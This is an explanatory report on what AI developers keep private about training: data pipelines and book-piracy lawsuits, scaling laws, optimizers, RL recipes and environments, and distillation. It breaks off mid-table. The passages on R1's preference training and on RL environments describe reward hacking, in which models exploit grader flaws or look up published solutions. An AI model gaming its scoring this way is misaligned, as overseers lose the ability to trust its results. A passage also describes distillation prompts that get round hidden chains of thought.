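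*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) separately tested the choice of prompt, rewriting model and source text by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination. The researchers used the best combination to produce a public dataset of 486 billion tokens. Closed developers that rewrite text must make the same choices, but they don't publish their prompts.

### A partly described pipeline: Llama 3

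Meta described much of the Llama 3 data pipeline. It built its own text extractor and found that Markdown formatting symbols made the models worse. It removed duplicate web addresses, documents and lines, deleting any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Engineers saw that deleting repeated lines also removed good text, but they kept the step because test results improved. Meta scored the quality of pages with classifiers trained on Llama 2's judgments. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

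Meta did not publish the cut-off scores, the weights of individual sources within those four categories, or the dataset. It said only that the text came from "a variety of data sources".

Meta had been more open about its sources in early 2023. According to *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the first LLaMA model listed Common Crawl, Wikipedia, GitHub, arXiv and several other collections. It also reported that training went through Wikipedia and books twice and everything else once. One source was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in July 2023, and their complaint relied on the paper's list of sources.

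The Llama 3 report gives percentages for its pretraining data mixture but does not name the sources. Legal risk explains the missing names better than competition does, since a rival could guess that Meta used Wikipedia and GitHub but would need many experiments to find a good mixture. The published percentages are too broad to help a rival much, though, so Meta may have kept the detailed weights private for competitive reasons.

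### What the book lawsuits revealed

The lawsuit *Kadrey v. Meta* made public some of Meta's internal discussions and experiments. One document proposed that Meta not disclose its use of Library Genesis, a large online collection of pirated books. According to press accounts of the court filings, Meta also ran ablations in which it replaced part of an earlier Llama model's training data with books from that collection. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, rose by about 4.5% with science, technology and fiction books and by about 6% with fiction alone.

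In court, Meta argued that any single book changed benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. Both results can be true, because a whole library can have a clear effect even if one book has no measurable effect. Each result also suited its purpose, since Meta's engineers wanted to know whether to use the books and its lawyers wanted to show that no author's work mattered much.

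The value of books also depends on the rest of the data. When Li, Fang and colleagues added Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to poorly filtered web text, their models improved by about two points, but adding the same sources to their best web text lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. Meta's old ablations are therefore weak evidence of what books would add to a current model. In June 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing Meta presented too little evidence that the models harmed the market for their books.

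In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had acquired its books. The company downloaded Books3 and at least five million copies from Library Genesis in 2021, and at least two million from another pirate library in 2022. In 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books legally. Anthropic then bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claims.

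The order reveals more about how Anthropic obtained books than about how heavily it weighted them in training. Keeping the acquisition method secret has little value, since any wealthy company can buy and scan books. The data filters and weights are more useful to a rival, and neither lawsuit made a full set of them public.

### The EU's training summary

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released the template in July 2025, and the duty took effect that August for new models. The template has three parts:

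- General information covers the types of data, the approximate size of each, the languages, and the date of the newest material.
- Data sources include public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Providers must name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped web domains, normally the top 10% by volume.
- Data processing covers how the provider respects copyright owners who opt out, and how it removes illegal content.

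The Act requires a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed, so that providers can protect trade secrets. The template does not require mixture weights, classifier examples, cut-off scores or rewriting prompts. Providers need only state whether they have licensed data from rights holders, and which types of data the licences cover. They don't have to name public datasets that make up no more than 3% of the public data of their type. The top size band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so Llama 3's 15.6 trillion would fall in the same band as a dataset ten times larger.

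The template therefore requires information that is far more useful to copyright owners than to competitors. OpenAI has published its summary for GPT-6 Astra, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has published one for its small open model SmolLM3. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the European market before August 2025.

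## Which scaling and hyperparameter knowledge stays private?

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*), so they use small trial runs to choose its size, number of training tokens and hyperparameters. The general methods for interpreting these trials are public, but closed developers keep private the numbers they have fitted and their rules for deciding which small-scale results to trust.

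### The scaling law that made models too big

In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, by about 5% with each doubling of the parameter count. They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between a larger model and more text. In their experiments the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only about 1.9 times as much text.

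Developers built very large models and trained them on little text for their size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on 300 billion tokens, no more than the smaller GPT-3. MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported results from more than 400 smaller models. In one set of experiments, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so a developer should increase them together. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and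 cost less to run.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found out why the two laws disagreed by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting his method in steps. The table gives the exponent for model size on one of their two datasets.

| Method | Best model size grows as C to the power of |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
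| Also count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup, the early phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate towards the end of each run | 0.57 |
| Instead of that last change, tune the learning rate, batch size and one optimizer setting for each model size | 0.50 |

Kaplan's mistakes mostly affected small models. Leaving out the last layer understated the compute of his larger models by about 10% and that of his smallest by about 90%. He also used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than some small models should have trained in total, so they needed extra text to get past it. These errors made the best model size for small compute budgets look smaller than it was, so the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it did.

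Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had attributed the error in Kaplan's scaling rule to his learning-rate schedule, but Porian and colleagues found that the schedule explained little of it. DeepMind had therefore found a better rule without knowing why the old one was wrong. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an explanation partly similar to Porian's, attributing the error to parameters that Kaplan left out of his count and to his use of small models.

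Kaplan's law was public, yet it misled developers for about two years, including DeepMind when it built Gopher. By the six-FLOP rule of thumb, MT-NLG used about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, that budget would have suited a model with about 85 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. An equally mistaken private law could last longer, because outsiders could not check it. If DeepMind had kept its correction secret, rivals might have kept building oversized models for some time. However, rediscovering the correction would have taken little compute. The largest budgets in Porian's experiments were about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one twenty-thousandth of Gopher's.

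### Working out a training budget

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with 70 billion parameters, or 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use this ratio as a rule of thumb. Together with the formula for compute, it determines both the size of the model and the length of the run:

1. Compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens.
2. Tokens are about 20 × parameters, so compute is about 120 × parameters².
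3. For a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, parameters² is about 8.3 × 10²², which gives about 290 billion parameters.
4. Twenty tokens for each parameter gives about 5.8 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues project nearly the same answer, 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But their estimates varied with the method. For Gopher's compute budget, the estimated best size ranged from 40 billion to 70 billion parameters.

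The Chinchilla scaling law is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little text. The best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens minimizes the sum of these two terms, so it depends on the fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. A developer with unusual data would therefore have to fit its own constants.

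### Why developers now depart from the rule

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of training compute, so the 20-token rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so serving 100 trillion tokens with the 290-billion-parameter model would take about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times its training compute. A developer could halve the model and double its training text with the same training compute, which would also halve the serving compute. The smaller model would probably have only a slightly higher loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat near the best size.

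Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Reinforcement learning (RL) is also a reason to prefer a smaller model, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the rule because it could apply to either stored or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens come to about 22 per stored parameter, which fits the rule, but 400 per active parameter, which does not. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models. They cited earlier work in which the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew, but warned that this work might understate the benefit because it used a fixed number of training tokens. A developer that relied on the earlier result might have avoided an architecture that DeepSeek and others later used successfully.

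Developers can also run short of text to train large models. Under DeepMind's projections, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. Developers who run short have to choose between repeating text, using lower-quality sources and training a smaller model than their budget allows. The best choice depends on a developer's own data, so it is hard for others to copy.

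### Why settings fail when a model grows

A learning rate that works for a small model may not work for a large one. Adam, a widely used optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Each number a layer computes is a sum with about as many terms as the model is wide, so if the model becomes eight times wider, the same small weight changes can change that sum by eight times as much.

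In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple image-recognition network from 256 to 8,192 units and found that the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the smallest network gave very poor results on the largest, or made training fail.

Their solution, called maximal update parametrization (μP), changes how the learning rate and starting weights depend on width, so that each layer changes by a similar amount at any size. For a transformer that trains with Adam and becomes eight times wider, the rule is:

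| Part of the model | Learning rate | Variance of the random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Same | Same |
| Hidden layers | 8 times smaller | 8 times smaller |
| Output layer | 8 times smaller | 64 times smaller |

The standard method keeps the same learning rate everywhere and makes the output layer's starting variance only eight times smaller. μP also changes attention, which scores how relevant each earlier token is. It divides the scores by the length of the vectors being compared, instead of by the square root of that length as standard transformers do. The researchers found that all these changes had to be made together. A wide model with the standard setup did worse than a μP model even after they retuned its learning rate.

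A developer can tune a small μP model and copy the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and beat the results that OpenAI had published for that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model. This suggests that OpenAI's published settings were not the best available, even though OpenAI had much more compute than most researchers.

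The method's theory covers changes in width, while the evidence for transferring settings across depth, batch size and training length comes from experiments. Weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights to discourage memorisation, does not transfer, nor do similar settings. A new dataset may also require tuning again.

Later researchers extended the rule to depth. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/√L in a model with L layers, and a 2025 method called CompleteP multiplies it by 1/L.

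The μP rule is public and comes with free software. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, so the company knew about the rule before it finished training GPT-4, but OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4 used it. A developer that uses μP can still keep its tuned settings secret, along with any adjustments it needs for mixture-of-experts models.

### Muon and the problem of unstable training

An optimizer can make a training run cheaper or make it fail. Adam and its variant AdamW adjust the size of each weight's update separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts the updates for a whole grid of weights together. Each update pushes the grid in several independent directions, usually much harder in some than in others. Muon makes all the pushes about equally strong, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become about 1. This lets the model learn from directions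 that a few dominant ones would otherwise outweigh.

Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that the Muon optimizer needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. It then had to solve a stability problem before using Muon to train Kimi K2, its model with about one trillion parameters. In a smaller trial, some attention scores had grown above 1,000, which can cause sudden jumps in the loss.

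Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, checks the largest score in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer). If that score exceeds 100, MuonClip shrinks the two sets of weights that produce it. For example, it would halve both sets to bring a score of 400 down to 100. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This is good evidence that the method can work at that scale, but Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without clipping to see whether it would fail.

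*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training most of the model with Muon and a few parts, such as the input and output layers, with AdamW. DeepSeek normalises the vectors that produce the attention scores, which keeps the scores from growing too large, so it does not need Moonshot's clipping step. It also rescales Muon's updates so that it can reuse settings already tuned for AdamW. Even public methods can therefore depend on years of a developer's own tuning.

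Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) propose a more general fix in *Musec*. Their method reduces the directions that are too strong and leaves the others unchanged. With a limit of 1, strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would become 1, 1 and 0.1. In their tests, the best version stayed stable at settings where other forms of Muon failed, but only matched them when they were well tuned. The method could therefore help developers without good settings avoid failed runs, but would add little for those that already had them.

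Developers also disagree about when to use Muon. The team behind Tucano 2, a Portuguese-language model, compared AdamW with a combination of AdamW and Muon in a pilot run on about 25 billion tokens. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the combination cut the volatility of the gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust the weights, from 0.191 to 0.077. The team then used it for the full run. But in small-scale tests, *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that Muon tends to progress quickly at first and slow down later. If that also happens in large models, a short pilot could make Muon look better than it would over a full run.

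Chinchilla's developers saw the opposite problem with AdamW. Their AdamW model finished clearly ahead of one trained with Adam but overtook it only about 80% of the way through the run, so stopping the comparison halfway would have led them to choose the wrong optimizer.

The best optimizer may also depend on the training stage. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that developers training AI agents with RL should treat the optimizer, its learning rate and its other settings as a single recipe. Knowing that a rival uses Muon is therefore much less useful than knowing the rival's full settings.

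### What closed developers still keep private

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish three main kinds of scaling knowledge for their current models:

- **Scaling fits:** the constants that predict loss for their own data and architecture, and the best number of tokens per parameter.
- **Schedules:** how the learning rate and batch size change during a run. Tucano 2's developers published theirs, with 2,000 steps of warmup, 9,000 at a constant rate and about 1,000 of decline in the pilot.
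- **Scale-up rules:** how large and how long a trial must be, and how consistent its results must be, before the developer uses a change in its main run.

Scaling fits are probably the hardest of these to reuse. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their constants depended on the vocabulary and tokenization, so a rival with a different setup could not simply copy them. A scale-up rule should be easier to reuse because it may be a general lesson about which improvements last.

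Porian and colleagues found, for example, that shortening the warmup and tuning the learning rate and batch size lowered the loss substantially in their smaller training runs but only slightly in larger ones. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training helped in the larger runs too. A researcher who tested only the smallest models would have seen a large gain in both cases. Their largest model had 901 million parameters, so even these results may not hold for a frontier model.

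A developer's advantage may come from how far it can reliably extrapolate from small training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used trials of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to plan a model with nearly 200 times more compute, and they had only two large runs to check the result. OpenAI extrapolated much further when it predicted GPT-4's loss, and its unpublished methods would help a rival avoid expensive mistakes.

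### How much this knowledge is worth

Researchers disagree about how much these choices matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. He was speaking about secrets in general, and he has a commercial interest in protecting them. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape, such as its balance of width and depth, had little effect on loss, and that the learning-rate schedule made little difference once a model had trained for long enough.

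However, closing a small gap in loss can take much more compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported that a 6-layer model performed within 3% of a 48-layer one of similar size. By their own scaling law, in which loss is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is compute, closing a 3% gap would take about 84% more compute. Their finding about schedules is also of limited use to developers, who usually stop training long before a model has learned all it can. Porian and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate during training substantially helped shorter runs.

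Still, public research has made many of the largest gains available to everyone. Any developer can use the Chinchilla rule, μP and Muon, and a team with modest compute can fit its own scaling laws. Porian and colleagues found that tuning hyperparameters took about as much compute as fitting the scaling law. The remaining private knowledge probably gives its holders a modest gain in efficiency and fewer failed runs.

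A customer cannot work out a learning-rate schedule from a finished model's speed or price, so a rival would probably have to get it from documents, code or people.

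## What is in a post-training and reinforcement learning recipe?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said reinforcement learning (RL) had taught the model to reason this way, but showed customers only a summary of the chain of thought and did not publish the training tasks, the scoring rules or the amount of training. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many tests, and explained how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is therefore a useful guide to what closed developers' recipes contain, although those recipes have probably grown much larger since.

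### The stages of a recipe

Post-training usually starts with supervised training on examples of good answers. The secrets are the examples, their sources and the filters used to select them. DeepSeek's main dataset for this stage of R1 had about 805,000 examples, averaging 5,400 tokens each. About half were mathematics and a quarter were code. For most reasoning questions, DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model answer several times and kept only the correct answers. It also discarded answers that mixed languages or were hard to read.

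Preference training, such as RLHF, scores the model's answers with a reward model trained on comparisons of answer pairs by people or an AI judge. Developers keep the comparisons and the judges' instructions private. For R1, DeepSeek asked its V3 model to judge each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers across the final 66,000 pairs, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer answers just for being long.

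RL on checkable tasks needs no reward model, because software can grade the answers. Developers keep the tasks and the grading rules private. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to grade automatically.

Writing the rules for grading answers can take as much work as writing the tasks. DeepSeek drew on programming sites for some of its supervised data, but those sites do not publish their tests, so it had a model write programs that generated new ones. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose from the rest those that known wrong solutions failed.

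RL in agent environments trains the model on tasks that take many steps and require tools, such as a web browser. DeepSeek did little of this for R1, and it had not used RL on a large scale for software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Closed developers have since invested heavily in this stage.

Training for safety and character runs alongside the other stages or after them. DeepSeek labelled the answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, trained a second reward model on them, and included 12,000 questions about harmful topics in the final RL stage. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents, Claude's constitution and the Model Spec, about how their models should behave. Neither company publishes the full sets of training examples and graders it uses to train models to follow its document, or how much training each principle gets.

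### Why the order matters

The order and length of the stages are also part of the recipe. DeepSeek tested R1 after each stage, along with R1-Zero, a separate model trained with RL alone. The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
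|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 after a few thousand supervised examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 after RL on checkable tasks | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after about 805,000 supervised examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 after RL with both rules and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The first supervised stage made R1 more pleasant to use than R1-Zero but worse at mathematics, and the next stages restored its mathematical performance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that preference rewards work only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

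DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With longer training on these rewards, the reward model's scores kept rising while the trained model's results on programming problems fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. A rival without this information might have to overtrain several models to learn when to stop.

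Even a published recipe can be unclear. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek restarted from V3's pretrained weights for the second supervised stage, but the survey describes that stage as continuing from the RL-trained model. If DeepSeek's description is right, the earlier RL gains reached the final model only through examples the RL-trained model had generated.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

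DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from V3's pretrained weights, using a short instruction to write the reasoning before the answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required format, and did not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because its researchers had seen models exploit them.

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in 2024. Each step works as follows:

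1. The model answers each of 32 questions 16 times, which gives 512 answers.
2. Software gives each answer a reward, r.
3. For each question, the software compares every answer with the other 15. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
4. The optimizer adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

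For example, suppose that four of the 16 answers to a question are correct and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving out the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The advantages change with the number of correct answers:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
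|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a strong effect on the model, which learns nothing from questions it always or never answers correctly.

Two further terms limit how far the model moves in one step. GRPO multiplies the advantage by ρ, the probability of each token under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. If a token in a correct answer becomes 1.1 times as likely, its contribution rises from 1.73 to 1.90. The first term, a clip, removes any extra credit for raising ρ beyond 1 + ε. Researchers often set ε at about 0.2, but DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1 because a low value cut off learning from many tokens. It also found that too high a value could make training unstable. The second term is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.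 DeepSeek replaced this copy every 400 steps.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. In a test with a smaller DeepSeek model, PPO came close to GRPO once the researchers tuned one of its settings, but did much worse at the usual default. GRPO's main advantages were needing less memory and less tuning.

### What R1 gained and what it cost

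R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of doing so. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and answer length and the score both jumped.

Training used 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the supervised examples. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That estimate excludes V3's pretraining, which took about 18 times as many chip-hours, and the earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model.

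DeepSeek's first report, in January 2025, left out the cost but included a short account of methods that had failed. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in September, added the cost and much more detail about the data. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, peer review meant that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), says that DeepSeek released the models and "data samples". Other developers can therefore copy the method and most of the settings, but they have to assemble much of the task set themselves.

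### What an RL environment contains

Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, drew on input from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and everything that determines the effect of those actions, such as files or a simulated application. Each task combines an environment with a prompt and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the result.

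One environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task could be to make a table of revenue by region from raw data, which the grader would compare with a reference solution. Such an environment can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often has only one task, such as fixing a bug in a software project, with a set of tests that a correct fix should pass.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that preventing reward hacking was the most important quality requirement. A model may search for a published solution, or find the programmers' later fix in a project's saved history. Builders usually have to revise a grader many times before it stops rewarding such shortcuts. Graders can also be too crude. A grader that only runs tests gives the same score to every program that passes, even if some are much better designed than others.

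Task difficulty also matters, for the reason shown in the GRPO example. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. Developers also want tasks with a range of difficulty, so that a model can learn from easier ones until harder ones come within reach.

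Good environments are therefore hard to mass-produce. Interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work, partly because contractors may use a language model to write the tasks. One researcher complained that many copies of websites were buggy and useless.

Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. Most tasks cost less than that to buy, so a faulty task can waste more money in compute than it cost. Mechanize benefits from this argument because it gives developers a reason to pay more for quality.

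### The market for environments

Environment companies sell to most of the large developers, but much of the trade is private. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 new companies in the market and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser on customers' behalf. Older data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing also sell environments, and developers build some themselves.

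| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, and the other prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews. At $20,000 each, 300 websites would cost $6 million, a small sum for OpenAI.

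Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's actual spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected it to grow three to five times into 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic may not have carried out its plan and Wing VC counted only some vendors. Even $1 billion would be small beside the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain say OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

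Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as ordinary ones. A seller that could otherwise supply four or five developers would need roughly that premium to cover its lost sales. Developers who pay it must think that keeping a task set from rivals is worth several times the price of an ordinary deal. Vendors also learn what their customers are training models to do, and breaches at data contractors have exposed some of that information. Interviewees said developers were building more environments in-house partly for confidentiality.

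Environments may stay useful longer than current RL methods. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he was optimistic about environments but pessimistic about RL, according to Dataconomy (2025). He invests in Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of environments, but his distinction is reasonable because developers can also use environments to test models or to produce successful attempts to use as supervised examples. One founder said that developers behind the frontier preferred to produce supervised examples because large-scale RL is hard to run.

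### How RL performance grows with compute

Developers can predict pretraining results from small runs, but RL has been harder to predict. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia chips to look for a similar rule. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

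R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling it approaches, C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The two invented recipes below both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast recipe has M = 500 hours and a ceiling of 50%, and the slow one has M = 2,000 hours and a ceiling of 60%.

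| Chip-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 32,000 | 50% | 58% |

A developer that compared the recipes for only 2,000 hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues saw the same reversal in the ranking of real methods. They also showed that a developer can often avoid the mistake by fitting the curve to early data from a run and extrapolating. Using the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, they accurately predicted its results at 100,000 hours.

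Some small details changed the ceiling. In large-scale RL, one group of chips usually generates answers while another updates the weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When the researchers calculated the final layer at higher precision on both groups, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. This change could fit in a few lines of code. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already published the idea. Changes to how the software averaged the loss or ordered the tasks mostly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling.

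Researchers have not settled on one formula for RL scaling. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a power law to results from 63 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. But Khatri and colleagues found that power laws were less stable than their S-shaped curve. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL follow power laws as compute grows. Closed developers can fit formulas like these to much larger runs.

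Closed developers have said little about how much compute they use for RL. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much for o3 as for o1. xAI said at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had made a similar increase over Grok 3, and its chart showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on RL but were working quickly to raise that to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish the share of compute they use for RL in their current flagship models.

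### What a model's answers reveal

Customers can see that a model reasons before it answers, so the idea could not stay secret after o1's release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice. Customers cannot tell from the answers which tasks, rewards or settings produced this ability, but a rival may not need to know, because it can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

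DeepSeek found that distilling a stronger model's reasoning into a small model worked better than training the small model directly with RL. It trained six smaller models on R1's supervised examples, and one with 32 billion parameters scored about 73% on AIME. The same starting model scored about 47% after DeepSeek trained it directly with RL.

The chain of thought is especially useful for this purpose because it contains the intermediate steps. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's chain of thought, along with user experience and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic showed users the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but mostly switched to summaries with its next generation of models.

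Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals trying to get around these limits. According to Anthropic, some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible explanation, which may differ from the reasoning the model actually used. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that it served as a reward model. Anthropic also said distillers could use a model to generate tens of thousands of RL tasks. A rival could thus obtain examples, graders and tasks from the finished product without breaking into the company's systems.

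### The 2026 distillation accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
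| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

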